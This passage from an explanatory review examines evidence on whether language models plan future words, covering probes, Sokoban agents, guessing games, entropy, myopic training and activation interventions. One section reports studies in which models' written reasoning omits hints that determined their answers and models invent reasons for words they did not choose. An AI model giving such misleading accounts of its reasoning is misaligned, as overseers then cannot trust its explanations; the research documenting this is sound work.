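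Arghal and colleagues then trained a probe on the model's activations from just before its written reasoning began, and used it to reconstruct a map of each grid. The probe identified about 70% of squares correctly, and it usually placed the model and the goal close to their true positions. They worked out the best moves on these decoded maps and compared them with the model's moves. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. They conclude that many apparent failures came from an inaccurate representation of the grid, not from a lack of direction towards the goal.

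This is a useful way to reclassify failures, but the figure is hard to interpret without a baseline. If the goal is up and to the right in an open area, two of the four moves are correct, so a wrong move will often fit an inaccurate map by chance. The researchers could estimate how often this happens by randomly shifting the positions on the real grid by about as much as the probe misplaced them, then counting how many wrong moves would become correct.

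The model's moves also fitted the real grid better than they fitted the decoded map, at about 87% against 82.5% on average across grid sizes. Arghal and colleagues suggest that this is because their decoding method reduced a blurred position to a single square. If so, some of the map's errors came from the method, not the model. The model can also refer back to the grid while it reasons, and a probe can read information that the model doesn't use. When the researchers replaced activations in one layer at a time with those from a changed grid, the model's move stayed the same in all 456 runs. Replacing them in every layer at once always changed the move. The decoded map may reflect something that guides the model, but these experiments don't show that it does.

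A second probe predicted the model's next ten moves. Using activations recorded before the model wrote out its reasoning, it got the first five moves right in 7.3% of runs, compared with 0.1% for random guesses. But paths often run straight for several squares, so guessing the same direction five times would also beat random guesses.

### A network that plays Sokoban

In at least one case, researchers inferred planning from behaviour and others later checked the inference by looking inside the system. The case involves Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level impossible to finish.

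In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues used trial and error to train a recurrent network, which repeatedly updates an internal state, to play Sokoban. They gave it no search procedure and no explicit model of the game. The network did well on levels it had not seen, and solved more when it had extra time to compute before moving. Guez and colleagues took both results as signs of planning.

Neither sign was conclusive. A good set of cue-driven rules can also work on new levels, and extra time could help a network that only needed longer to process the board. In 2025 Thomas Bush and colleagues examined the activations of a network of this type. Their probes could read which way the network would later push boxes across particular squares. They could also make the network follow a different route by changing the activations to represent that route. The network was planning, as the behavioural signs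 had suggested.

The same signs are harder to use with language models. Guez and colleagues could give their network more time without changing anything else, because it could update its internal state again without making a useful move. A language model has to process more tokens to get more time, and if those tokens contain written reasoning, the plan may be in the text.

Generalisation is also harder to judge in a language model, because a problem that seems new may resemble one in its training text. The researchers knew which levels their network had trained on, and it had learned from rewards in a single game. Finding a plan inside a language model is harder too. The Sokoban network's internal state was laid out like the board, so Bush and colleagues knew where to look for a plan about each square. A language model has no comparable map of the sentence it is about to write.

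## Can resampling or self-reports reveal a plan?

The star graphs and the Sokoban levels gave the solver a goal, but a model playing 20 questions has to choose its own. In this game, one player thinks of an object and answers yes-or-no questions until the other player guesses it. A model that chose an object and kept to it without writing it down would have something very like a goal word, so several groups have used games like this to look for hidden choices.

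### Asking for the ending again

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argue that a chatbot playing twenty questions doesn't choose an object for the player to guess. It produces answers that fit its earlier ones, and each answer shrinks the set of objects that still fit. Suppose the player gives up and the chatbot says the object was a rabbit. If the player regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name something else that fits the earlier answers just as well, such as a squirrel. Shanahan and colleagues argue that this couldn't happen if the chatbot had chosen a rabbit at the start.

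People can play this way too. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026) describes a web version of the game for students and compares it to a "surprise" version described by the physicist John Wheeler. In Wheeler's story, the players who answer the questions secretly agree not to choose an object. Their only rule is that some object must fit all the answers given so far.

Regenerating the reply shows that the conversation hadn't fixed the object, but the model may still have represented one. The model's activations depend only on the text so far, so they are the same before each attempt, and only the sampling differs. A model could represent "rabbit" strongly and "squirrel" weakly, and sampling would still occasionally produce "squirrel". Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether a model explicitly represents the possible objects. They point out that a chatbot could easily fix its object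 by recording it in a monologue hidden from the player.

The chatbot could name a rabbit every time without having chosen one at the start. The answers might leave only one likely object by the end of the game, or the chatbot might favour rabbits whenever someone asks it for an animal.

### Thinking of a number

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Do Not Have Human-Like Working Memory*, devised a test that never asks the model to reveal its choice. Every conversation began with a request to think of a whole number between 1 and 10, followed by a prewritten reply in which the model said it had. In 200 of these conversations the researchers asked whether the number was 1, in another 200 whether it was 2, and so on up to 10. If a person picked a number each time and answered honestly, the shares of "yes" answers for the ten numbers would add up to about 1.

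Seven of the 17 models never said yes to any number, and another four had sums below 0.05. Huang and colleagues suggest that these models were estimating how likely a guess was to be right, which is usually unlikely. A few models came close to 1, including Llama 3.1 8B at 0.98 and one version of GPT-4o at 1.085. GPT-4o's result looks like luck, because its sum was 2.18 when the researchers changed the range to 1 to 3, and 0.08 when they changed it to 1 to 20.

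A sum of 1 is also a poor sign of a hidden choice in a language model. Because the opening never changed, any number the model represented there would have been the same in every run. A model that had settled on 7 and answered honestly should say yes to 7 nearly every time and no to everything else. A model that said yes to a random tenth of the questions would also score 1. When the models said yes, they strongly favoured 7. People also favour 7, so the models may have learned from human text that it is a likely answer.

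Huang and colleagues also asked two models to imagine an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing it with familiar things, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o-Mini contradicted itself in all 200 trials and GPT-4o in 173. The researchers attribute this to the models having no imagined object to consult. But GPT-4o still contradicted itself in 158 trials when they named the object in every question, and in 145 when they also supplied the correct order of the comparison objects, so most of the contradictions must have some other cause.

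In a third test, the models had to think of four numbers and carry out a card-trick routine on them that always leaves two equal numbers. Without written reasoning, the best model, Llama 3.1 405B, gave two equal numbers in 26% of trials. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing, did so every time. The routine has many steps that depend on earlier ones, so the models may have failed more because they can do only limited computation without writing than because they can't retain a choice.

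### Hidden numbers and words in later tests

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, checked for a hidden choice throughout a game of yes-or-no questions. They gave a model ten numbers and told it to choose one secretly, then had another model question it. After every answer, they copied the conversation and asked in the copy which number the first model had chosen, so this question never appeared in the main game.

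The number changed from one turn to the next 17% of the time for Seed-1.6, 38% for DeepSeek-V3.1, 43% for GPT-4o and 100% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These models always took their most likely token, so sampling can't explain the changes. A judge model found no contradictions in the answers that GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave during the main game, so a player would have had no reason to suspect the number was changing.

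Luo and colleagues describe these changes as shifts in an internal belief, but their only evidence for the belief is the number the model gives when asked, and it may have picked that number only when asked. They also trained another model, Qwen-2.5-14B, to keep its answer stable when asked for its number. It then changed its number at 14% of turns instead of 37%, but still contradicted itself in every game. So a model can keep naming the same number without using it to answer the other player's questions.

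In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) had the model play a game in which it must choose a secret word and the player guesses its letters. After four turns, they made copies of the conversation. In one copy, they asked the model for the word. In each of five others, they asked whether a particular candidate was the word, using either the revealed word or another that fitted the same letters. The model passed if it said yes to the revealed word and no to the rest.

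Four open models passed in 2% to 12% of games when they had only the visible conversation. One of them, GPT-OSS-120B, often answered yes to several words. The models passed in 82% to 98% of games when they could keep their written reasoning from earlier turns, where they could record the word. Standard chat programs discard this reasoning between turns. Baldelli and colleagues report the same failure in the chat versions of GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

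They also offer a proof that a system whose replies depend only on the visible conversation cannot both leave more than one secret possible and answer consistently. In the proof, two games have the same transcript but different secrets. Some guess requires different replies in the two games, but the system's reply probabilities are the same in both, so it must go wrong in at least one.

This rules out a secret that can vary while the transcript stays the same, but not one that the transcript determines. A model that used "jazz" as its secret word in every game could play Hangman perfectly without any private memory. The text also determines a planned rhyme. If a model computes "rabbit" at the end of the first line, later positions can retrieve it through attention or compute it again. Failing at Hangman is therefore poor evidence that a model can't plan a couplet.

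### Sampling from every prefix

Regenerating a reply samples from only one point in a text. A researcher could instead cut a finished couplet after each word of its second line, draw many completions from each of these prefixes, and record the word that ends the line. Entropy then measures how uncertain this goal word still is:

H = −Σ p(g) log₂ p(g)

Here p(g) is the share of completions that end in the word g. Suppose that 100 completions drawn after the first line of the carrot couplet include 62 that end in "rabbit", 30 that end in "habit" and 8 that end in something else. If the last group counts as one class, the entropy is

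0.62 × 0.69 + 0.30 × 1.74 + 0.08 × 3.64 ≈ 1.24 bits

Two equally likely words would give 1 bit, and a certain outcome would give 0 bits. If the other words differ from one another, treating them as one class makes the figure slightly too low. The table continues the example with more invented numbers.

| Second line so far | "rabbit" | "habit" | Other | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing yet) | 62 | 30 | 8 | 1.24 bits |
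| "His hunger was" | 60 | 32 | 8 | 1.26 bits |
| "His hunger was like" | 85 | 7 | 8 | 0.76 bits |
| "His hunger was like a starving" | 97 | 1 | 2 | 0.22 bits |

A model that improvises could produce the same numbers as one that settled on "rabbit" when it wrote "like", because "like" makes an animal more likely and "habit" less likely, whatever the reason for writing it. The noun-first and article-first systems described earlier have identical output probabilities, so their entropies would also be identical at every prefix.

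The mathematics leads to the same conclusion. Let G be the goal word and Xₜ the next word. Averaged over the possible next words, the fall in entropy is their mutual information, given the text so far:

H(G | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) − H(G | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, Xₜ) = I(Xₜ; G | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Mutual information measures how much knowing either the next word or the goal word helps predict the other. Because it is symmetric, it doesn't show whether the model chose "like" to prepare for "rabbit" or wrote "rabbit" because it had already written "like".

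Low entropy shows that the context nearly fixes the outcome, but it doesn't show that the model represents that outcome. A formal British letter that opens with "Dear Sir" will almost certainly close with "Yours faithfully". The entropy of the closing is near zero from the first line, but the writer need not think about the closing until the end of the letter. If the researcher always takes the most likely token, the entropy will be zero everywhere, even if the model doesn't plan.

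High entropy doesn't rule out planning either. At 1.24 bits, the model might represent both "rabbit" and "habit" and write a line that suits whichever one the sampled words favour. It might also have one preferred word that sampling sometimes overrides. But high entropy is evidence against a single plan that always determines the ending. Resampling can therefore show where the outcome is still open, which helps researchers choose which positions to examine inside the model.

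### Asking a model to predict its answer

A researcher could also ask the model which word it plans to use. But the answer becomes part of the text, so the model may end the line with "rabbit" because it has just given that answer. To avoid this, the researcher can ask in one copy of the conversation and have the model write the line in another.

Dong and colleagues made a comparison of this kind for answer length. They asked models to estimate how many tokens they would write, and compared the estimates with the lengths of answers the models had given when not asked for an estimate. Base models' estimates had almost no rank correlation with the actual lengths, even when the prompt included examples. Most instruction-tuned models did only slightly better. Probes on the models' activations predicted the lengths much more accurately, and Dong and colleagues conclude that the models encode more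 about their coming answers than they can report.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because the probes were trained on many prompts paired with the lengths of the resulting answers. Training on human text probably doesn't help the models much, since people rarely say how many tokens they are about to write. A model may therefore estimate poorly because it lacks practice, rather than because it lacks information about the answer.

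Accurate predictions would also be hard to interpret. A model might predict that the carrot couplet will end in "rabbit" because rabbits eat carrots, a guess that a human reader could also make. A second model that has seen many examples of the first model's writing would be a useful control. If the first model still predicted its own endings better than the second did, it might be using information about itself that its past outputs don't reveal.

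### Explanations that leave out the hint

A model's explanation of its answer can omit something that affected the answer. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions with misleading cues. In one version, the correct answer to every worked example was "A". In another, the user suggested a wrong answer. These cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points, but the models' written reasoning almost never mentioned them.

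Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test in 2025 on models trained to reason at length. They asked each question with and without a hint, and looked at cases where the model gave the hinted answer only when it saw the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in about 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%.

These studies are good evidence that written reasoning can leave out a cause of the answer. They don't show that the model had selected the answer before it began to reason, because the hint could have biased the reasoning a little at each step. Comparing answers with and without the hint revealed the hint's influence even when the model's explanation didn't mention it.

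The omissions could come from the human text that models learn from. People who write worked solutions usually justify an answer from the facts of the question, and almost never write that they picked "A" because the previous answers were all "A". A model that learned to write such solutions would tend to give the same kind of justification, whatever determined its answer.

The same thing can happen when a model describes its own method. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, and it described carrying the 1, as taught in school. Inside the model, they found one pathway that estimated the rough size of the sum and another that worked out its last digit. If a model says that it thought of a rhyme first and built the line around it, it may likewise be repeating what poets say about their work.

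### Making a model accept a word as its own

Self-reports are more informative if they change when the internal state they describe changes. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) tested this on several Claude models. He showed a model a sentence, asked which word came to mind, and inserted a random word, such as "bread", as its reply. When he asked whether it had meant to say the word, the model usually said it was an accident.

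This answer alone doesn't require access to an earlier intention. The model could reread the sentence, detect that "bread" is unrelated to it, and disown the word. Its training data also includes many conversations in which people apologise for saying something odd, and Anthropic trains its models to resist words that users falsely attribute to them.

Lindsey then repeated the test, this time adding a vector representing "bread" to the model's activations at a point before the inserted reply. The model became more likely to say that it had meant the word. Adding the vector only after the reply, while the model was reading the question about it, had no similar effect. Lindsey also tried vectors for unrelated words as a comparison, and checked that the model could still copy out the original sentence. The effect was largest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

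Human text can't explain this difference, because the visible conversation was the same with and without the vector. The model's report must have depended partly on its earlier activations. Human text could still explain how the model justified the word. When it accepted "bread", it made up a reason why bread had come to mind.

The model's report that it had meant to say "bread" was also false, because Lindsey had chosen the word and written it into the conversation. The added vector may have resembled the state that normally comes before the model produces "bread", or it may have made the word seem to fit the context better. Either way, the report can depend on the model's internal state and still be wrong about where the word came from.

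The ability is also unreliable. In another of Lindsey's experiments, Opus 4.1 detected and named a concept added to its activations in only about 20% of trials, even under the best conditions he found. A model's denial that it planned "rabbit" is therefore weak evidence that it had no plan.

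## What does finding a future word inside the model show?

Because models' self-reports are unreliable, several research groups have looked for planned words in the activations instead. They usually use a probe, which is a small classifier trained on those activations.

### How to train a probe and judge its score

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's activation at the line break carries information about the rhyme word to come. The researcher gives the model 1,000 first lines and lets it finish each couplet. For every couplet, the researcher saves the activation h at the line break in one particular layer, along with the word that ended the second line. A linear probe turns h into a probability for each candidate word:

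p = softmax(Wh + b)

Here W is a grid of numbers and b is a list of numbers. The probe uses them to score each word, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Training adjusts W and b, without changing the model, until the probe gives high probabilities to the words the model wrote. The researcher then tests the probe on new couplets, because a probe with enough adjustable numbers can memorise its training examples.

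The probe's score on new couplets still has to be compared with a baseline. If 30% of the second lines end in "night", a probe that always guesses "night" will be right 30% of the time. A more demanding baseline is a classifier that sees the words of the first line but none of the model's activations. If this classifier does as well as the probe, the activations may contain nothing more specific than the topic or the rhyme sound. The activations depend entirely on the text so far, so a powerful enough text classifier could match any probe. A fair comparison therefore uses a classifier about as simple as the probe.

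A probe also overestimates what an activation contains if the probe learns to solve the task on its own, as Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) point out in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*. They avoided this by probing for a quantity that their probe couldn't calculate from the model's input. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues add that scores depend on the size of the probe, the amount of data and the training settings.

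### Reading an animal from a prompt

Dong and colleagues used probes to predict features of a whole response, such as the animal in a story, from the model's activations at the end of the prompt, and called this response planning. Hanna and Ameisen objected that a probe could also predict the later output of a model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6. When the model reaches 6, its activations must somehow reflect that number for it to print 8 next. A probe can then learn to predict the number ten places later by adding 20, even if the model works out each number only when it gets there.

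Hanna and Ameisen also checked whether the objection applies to the animal stories. They took the first sentences of 1,000 simple children's stories and asked models to continue each with a sentence that introduced a new animal. For each model, they kept the stories in which it chose one of its four most common animals, which usually left 600 or more stories. They then trained a probe to predict the animal from the activation at the last token of the prompt. The probe had one hidden layer of 64 units, the size at which Dong and colleagues had found that performance levelled off.

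They scored the probe by macro F1. For one animal, F1 combines precision P, the share of the probe's "fox" predictions that are right, with recall R, the share of fox stories that it identifies:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each animal, so rare animals count as much as common ones. Random guessing among four equally common animals would score about 0.25. On Llama-3 8B, the probe scored between 0.6 and 0.7 in every layer except the first, much as Dong and colleagues had found. It scored nearly 0.6 on the Qwen-3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, and below 0.5 on the others.

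These scores show that the activations carried information about the animal, but some of that information could have come from the setting. A story that opens beside a pond is more likely to continue with a frog than one that opens in a garage. The model's activations would reflect the pond in any case, and a probe could learn from its training examples to associate ponds with frogs.

Hanna and Ameisen therefore tested whether the activation affected the choice of animal. They paired each prompt with another that had led the same model to a different animal. While the model processed the first prompt, they replaced its activations at the last token, in every layer, with those from the second. If those activations had determined the animal, the model should have switched to the second prompt's animal. Every model tested did so in less than 10% of cases, and in most cases the animal didn't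 change.

Even these few switches may overstate the effect. The animal changed in some way in up to 30% of cases. If the swap only disturbed the model and made it choose one of the three other common animals at random, about a third of the changes would match the second prompt by chance.

The failure doesn't show that the model had no plan, however. Hanna and Ameisen note that the swap had more effect on Llama-3 8B, the only one of their models that Dong and colleagues had also studied. They also acknowledge that a plan might depend on several features, all of which would have to be changed to change the animal. The swap changed only the last token's activations, so the model could still have retrieved a choice it had made earlier, at the word "animal". The experiment does give good evidence that the last token's activations didn't settle the animal on their own.

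Hanna and Ameisen also base an argument on the wording of the stories. In one continuation, "a small, curious fox darted into the garage", the words before "fox" could describe many other animals. They do little to prepare for "fox", so the model did not need backward planning here. It could still have picked "fox" early and then written a sentence that would suit other animals equally well.

### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

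An activation could contain information about later text for two reasons, which Wu and colleagues set out to separate in 2024. In pre-caching, the model computes something because it will help predict later tokens, even though it doesn't help predict the next one. In the alternative, which they call breadcrumbs, the features most useful for predicting the next token are also useful later. For example, if a model represents the topic of a sentence to choose the next word, later positions can use that representation too.

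The difference comes from training. When a model predicts a token badly, training adjusts the computations at that position and also those at earlier positions that fed into it. To separate these effects, Wu and colleagues imagine that each position i has its own copy of the model's parameters, θᵢ. Let ℓⱼ be the loss at position j, a measure of how bad the prediction there was. The complete training signal is a sum of gradients, each of which describes how changing the parameters at one position would change the loss at another:

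Σᵢ Σ_{j≥i} ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ

In a grid with i down the side and j along the top, the terms with j = i lie on the diagonal. They improve the computation at each position to help the prediction made there. The off-diagonal terms, with j greater than i, improve it to help later predictions, so these are the terms that encourage pre-caching.

Wu and colleagues trained models without the off-diagonal terms and called them myopic. A myopic model can still use attention to read its earlier activations, but training never adjusts those activations to make them more useful later. The myopia gap is the price of this restriction:

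myopia gap = lowest loss of a myopic model − lowest loss of an ordinary model

If breadcrumbs are enough, the gap should be small.

Wu and colleagues first built an artificial task in which pre-caching should help. At each position n, the model receives a random number xₙ and a signal. Usually the signal tells it to output xₙ. With probability p, it tells the model to output a sum over the previous ten numbers instead:

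sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)

The easiest method is to calculate sin(10xₙ) when xₙ arrives and store the result, even though it doesn't help with the output at that position. Otherwise the model has to calculate ten sines at once when the signal comes, which is hard for a two-layer network.

| p | Myopic model's loss | Ordinary model's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.10 | 0.096 |
| 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.016 |
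| 0.3 | 1.03 | 0.0030 |
| 1.0 | 1.26 | 0.0074 |

The researchers divided each loss by p to make the rows easier to compare. They report that a model that always outputs zero has a loss of 1.26, so the myopic models had learned little about the sums. The ordinary model did far better even at p = 0.01, where about 90% of the stored sines are never needed (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90).

A linear probe confirmed that the ordinary model's first layer contained sin(10xₙ), where xₙ is the current number. Wu and colleagues designed the probe so that it would not calculate the sine itself. The correlation between xₙ and sin(10xₙ) is almost exactly zero, so a linear probe can't get the sine from the raw number, and the model must have calculated it.

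Wu and colleagues got a different result with ordinary text, when they trained small GPT-2 models (124 million parameters) on 4.6 million short passages. The ordinary model reached a loss of 3.28, the myopic model 3.40, and a third model, which couldn't use any earlier activations, 5.33. The myopic model therefore kept about 94% of the benefit of context, since (5.33 − 3.40) ÷ (5.33 − 3.28) ≈ 0.94.

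They also measured how much preparing for later tokens worsened the ordinary model's next-token predictions. They trained another network to predict the next token using the ordinary model's earlier activations, so that it never had to prepare anything for later. Its loss was 3.26, only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's, which suggests that the preparation did little harm. On a longer text, the myopic model predicted the first few tokens slightly better than the ordinary model and later tokens worse, as one would expect if pre-caching slightly worsens early predictions and improves later ones.

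In Pythia, a family of models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap grew with model size from 70 million parameters upwards. Wu and colleagues conclude that breadcrumbs explain most of what small models do and that pre-caching matters more in larger ones. The Pythia evidence is less direct than the GPT-2 evidence because these models had completed ordinary training before the researchers trained them further, with or without the off-diagonal terms. Myopic training may not have removed all the pre-caching they had learned, which would make the gap too small. The sudden change in training method may also have harmed larger models more.

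A model can pre-cache without planning for a goal word. The model in the artificial task stores sin(10xₙ), a value computed from its input, without representing any future output. A model that stores the sound of "grab it" at the end of a first line, because a rhyme will be due later, is also pre-caching. It may not choose the rhyming word until it reaches the point where the word is due.

Planning can happen without pre-caching too. If a model represents "accountant" to choose "an", the representation helps it predict the next token, so myopic training could produce it. If the model then reuses the representation to write "accountant", that would count as breadcrumbs by Wu and colleagues' definition.

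| What the model represents | Helps with the next token? | Represents a later output? | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sound of "grab it", kept for a later rhyme | No | No | Pre-caching |
| "rabbit", used only at the end of the line | No | Yes | Pre-caching |
| The topic of financial records | Yes | No | Breadcrumbs |
| "accountant", used to choose "an" | Yes | Yes | Breadcrumbs |

The size of the myopia gap is therefore weak evidence about whether a model plans, though a larger gap favours planning. The gap depends on why training produced the useful activations, not on whether they represent a future word.

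### How far ahead the information extends

Men, Cao and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to measure this in *Unlocking the Future*, using block-stacking problems from Blocksworld. They trained two models with 7 billion parameters, Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna-7B, until the models solved just over 60% of six-step problems with six blocks. Using 400 problems that the models had solved, the researchers then trained probes to predict which blocks the later steps would involve. The middle and upper layers contained some information about the next few steps, and the probes were less accurate for steps further ahead.

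The prompt makes some of this easy to guess, because it describes both the starting position and the goal, and any block that must end up elsewhere has to move at some point. A classifier that compared the two descriptions would beat chance without access to the model. Men and colleagues also chose test problems with only one shortest solution and kept only the cases the models got right, so the prompt fixed every later step. Finding a trace of those steps doesn't show that the model had worked them out in advance.

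Ustaomeroglu and colleagues used a vector-quantised autoencoder to avoid training a probe towards a particular answer. This network learns to compress a large set of activations into a single code from a fixed list and to reconstruct the activations from that code. Code A summarised the activations over the whole prompt in every layer but the last. Code B summarised the last layer's activation at a later position, just before the model chose a token. The researchers estimated the mutual information between A and B by counting how often each pair of codes occurred together. They divided each estimate by the largest in the same experiment, so the figures show how the information changes with distance but not its absolute amount.

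Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained small models on two artificial tasks. In the first, the models learned to write sentences that followed an invented grammar. The prompt's code was most informative about the first token the model wrote, and only about a fifth as informative about the token ten places later. In the second, the models had to find a path between two points in a graph by filling in either two or four missing nodes. There was no similar steady decline in this task, and on the shorter paths the prompt's code was more informative about the second missing node than the first. They compare this to a person working backwards from the goal.

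The contrast may come from the tasks as much as from the models. In an invented grammar, a token far into the sentence depends mainly on the tokens just before it. In a path-finding problem, the prompt limits the options for every node on the path, so the prompt and the later nodes would share information even if the model worked out each node only on reaching it. Computing a second code from the prompt's text alone and comparing the two curves could separate these explanations.

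A second experiment tested whether the models kept track of solutions they didn't use. Each graph had two correct paths and a decoy that didn't lead to the goal, and the three shared no intermediate nodes. For problems that a model solved, the researchers compared how much the prompt's code revealed about the unused correct path and about the decoy. A ratio above 1 means the code revealed more about the unused correct path.

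| Path length and training | Ratio | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Short, trained on the next token | 7.60 | 92% |
| Short, trained on several future tokens | 6.29 | 88% |
| Long, trained on the next token | 1.45 | 60% |
| Long, trained on several future tokens | 1.82 | 85% |

All four ratios are above 1, so the activations distinguished a path that reaches the goal from one that doesn't, even when the model took neither. Storing the graph wouldn't by itself explain this, since the prompt lists the links of all three paths. But the ratios don't show that the model compared candidate paths, because it could mark every node from which it can reach the goal and then move to any marked node.

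Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, offer an explanation for why activations often predict only the next few tokens. They suppose that a model plans a whole continuation s in light of the text so far, I, according to Bayes' rule:

P(s | I) ∝ P(I | s) × P(s)

The prior P(s) reflects the model's general expectations, and P(I | s) reflects how well a continuation fits the text. Yan and colleagues argue that people write differently from models, so a model is uncertain after a human prompt and relies more on its prior. As the model adds its own words, the text becomes more familiar and the plan shifts towards a better answer. If so, an activation from the start of the response would reflect a plan that the model later drops.

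To test this, Yan and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B to guess the heights of random British adults, one after another. Each model wrote 69 sequences of 60 numbers, always choosing its most likely next token. Each sequence began with a different height. They then used a form of linear regression to predict later numbers from earlier activations. The predictions were much worse for numbers further ahead. But when they looked a fixed eight tokens ahead, or about three numbers, the predictions improved as the sequence went on. The share of variance explained, R², rose to nearly 0.8 for Llama and close to 1.0 for Qwen.

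Yan and colleagues interpret the rise as a plan becoming firmer, but repetition could produce the same figures. A model that always takes its most likely token often falls into a loop, and a model that repeats "175, 168, 182" is as predictable as one that counts in twos. The fit could also be good by chance, because each regression for a given position had 69 examples and more than 3,500 numbers per activation to draw on, and Yan and colleagues describe no test on sequences left out of the fit. Their method leaves out most of those numbers, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Shuffling the later heights among the sequences and refitting the regression would show how high R² could climb by chance.

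Their other experiment measured only outputs. Each model was given 64 random numbers from a bell-shaped distribution and continued the list, then started again with the 64 numbers it had written as the examples. When the true average was 10, Llama's first number averaged −1.9 after the real samples and 9.4 after its own, which fits the idea that familiar text reduces an initial bias. But when the true average was −30, the figures were −31.8 and −34.3, so its own numbers made the bias worse. Qwen showed no statistically significant difference at any of the seven averages tested. The bias also faded as the models wrote more numbers, but a model that only reacted to the growing list could correct itself in this way too.

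### Rhymes at the line break

Ma and Rui compared rhyming couplets with ordinary text, which shows more clearly what a probe can achieve when a model has no particular word to plan for. They had models continue 1,200 passages from a large collection of English text. For each layer, they trained linear probes to predict the token the model would write a given number of places ahead. They counted a prediction as correct if the right token was among the probe's five most likely. The baseline relied only on how often each token appeared in the models' continuations.

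Accuracy fell steadily with distance. By eight tokens ahead, the probes did no better than the word-frequency baseline in any layer of the three largest models, Qwen3-32B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B. So these activations don't generally contain much that a linear probe can use to identify a word eight tokens away.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 1,200 couplets on varied topics. Ma and Rui removed the second lines, had each model write its own, and trained probes to predict the last word on 1,000 of the couplets, keeping 200 for testing. They needed the separate test set because a probe with a separate score for every token in Gemma's vocabulary has about 1.4 billion adjustable numbers (262,208 tokens × 5,376 numbers per activation), enough to memorise the training couplets. They also used a pronunciation dictionary to measure how often the probe's prediction rhymed correctly.

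The last word came about eight tokens after the line break on average, but probes at the line break predicted it far better than the probes on ordinary text had predicted words at the same distance. They also did much better than probes on the first words of the second line, which are closer to the rhyme. If activations only became more informative as the rhyme approached, the probes on the second line would have done better.

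The gap was greatest in large models. Ma and Rui compared accuracy at the line break with accuracy at the first token of the second line, in the layer where the two differed most. In the Gemma-3 family, the gap grew from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, the models with up to 8 billion parameters showed no clear gap, but the largest model in each family showed one.

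The model can still use attention to retrieve the rhyme from the line break or from the last word of the first line, so the drop after the line break doesn't mean that the information is lost. It may be concentrated at these points because they are convenient places to store it.

Ma and Rui give another reason for caution. If attention at the line break falls heavily on the earlier word "fright", the activation there will contain the sound of "fright", whether or not the model uses it later. A probe could choose a rhyming word from that sound alone. When they replaced the activation at the line break, only one of their models changed its rhyme much. They add that Claude's couplets may have quirks that make the endings easier to predict, and that the dictionary misses some valid rhymes.

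Ordinary text is also an easier baseline to beat than it seems, because its tokens are harder to predict than the end of a couplet. Eight tokens into a news story, the next token could be almost anything, including a comma or half of a name. A couplet nearly always ends in a complete word, and if the first line ends in "fright", that word is likely to be one of a few common rhymes such as "night", "light" or "sight". A probe that detected only the rhyme sound could list five of these and often include the right one.

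A stricter baseline would therefore predict the last word of the second line from the last word of the first, without using any activations. A researcher could also collect many first lines that end in "fright" and test whether a probe at the line break can tell which couplets will end in "night" and which in "light". The rhyme sound would be the same for both, so it couldn't distinguish them. The topic still might, since a line about a dark wood suggests "night". The probe would therefore also have to beat a classifier that predicts the last word from the text of the whole first line.

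## What does changing a model's internal state add?

A probe that predicts "night" from the activation at the line break may only have picked up the topic of the first line, and testing it on more couplets can't fully remove this doubt. Each prompt produces only one activation there, so ordinary runs can't show what the model would have written from the same prompt with a different activation. Researchers can find out by keeping the prompt fixed, changing the activation that may hold the plan, and letting the model continue.

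Reading a hidden state h adds nothing to what the prefix x already reveals about the future text Y. An intervention measures a different quantity:

P(Y | x, do(h = h′))

In P(Y | x, do(h = h′)), "do" means that the researcher has set the model's internal state, h, to a new value, h′. If this distribution differs from P(Y | x), changing the state changes what the model writes.

### Telling apart systems with the same outputs

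An intervention can distinguish the noun-first and article-first systems described earlier, which no sample of their writing can do. Suppose a researcher pauses both systems just before they write the article and tries to set the noun to "bookkeeper". The noun-first system will then write "a" every time, although it normally writes "an" 70% of the time. The article-first system hasn't looked up a noun yet, so there is nothing to set, and it will still write "an" 70% of the time.

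The hypotheses about the carrot couplet also predict different results if a researcher tries to replace a planned "rabbit" with "habit" at the line break, as the table shows.

| Hypothesis | Last word | Words before it |
|---|---|---|
| Learned habit or improvisation | No planned word to replace | No planned word to replace |
| Forward planning only | "habit" | Still "His hunger was like a starving" |
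| Forward and backward planning | "habit" | New words that suit "habit" |

A model that compares candidates before choosing one would behave like the model in the last row, so this experiment can't show whether a model compares candidates.

To be evidence of planning, the change must replace the goal word but keep the rhyme sound, because an improvising model would also use the rhyme sound. Replacing "rabbit" with "habit" does this. The new middle words must also suit the new goal word, not merely differ from the old ones.

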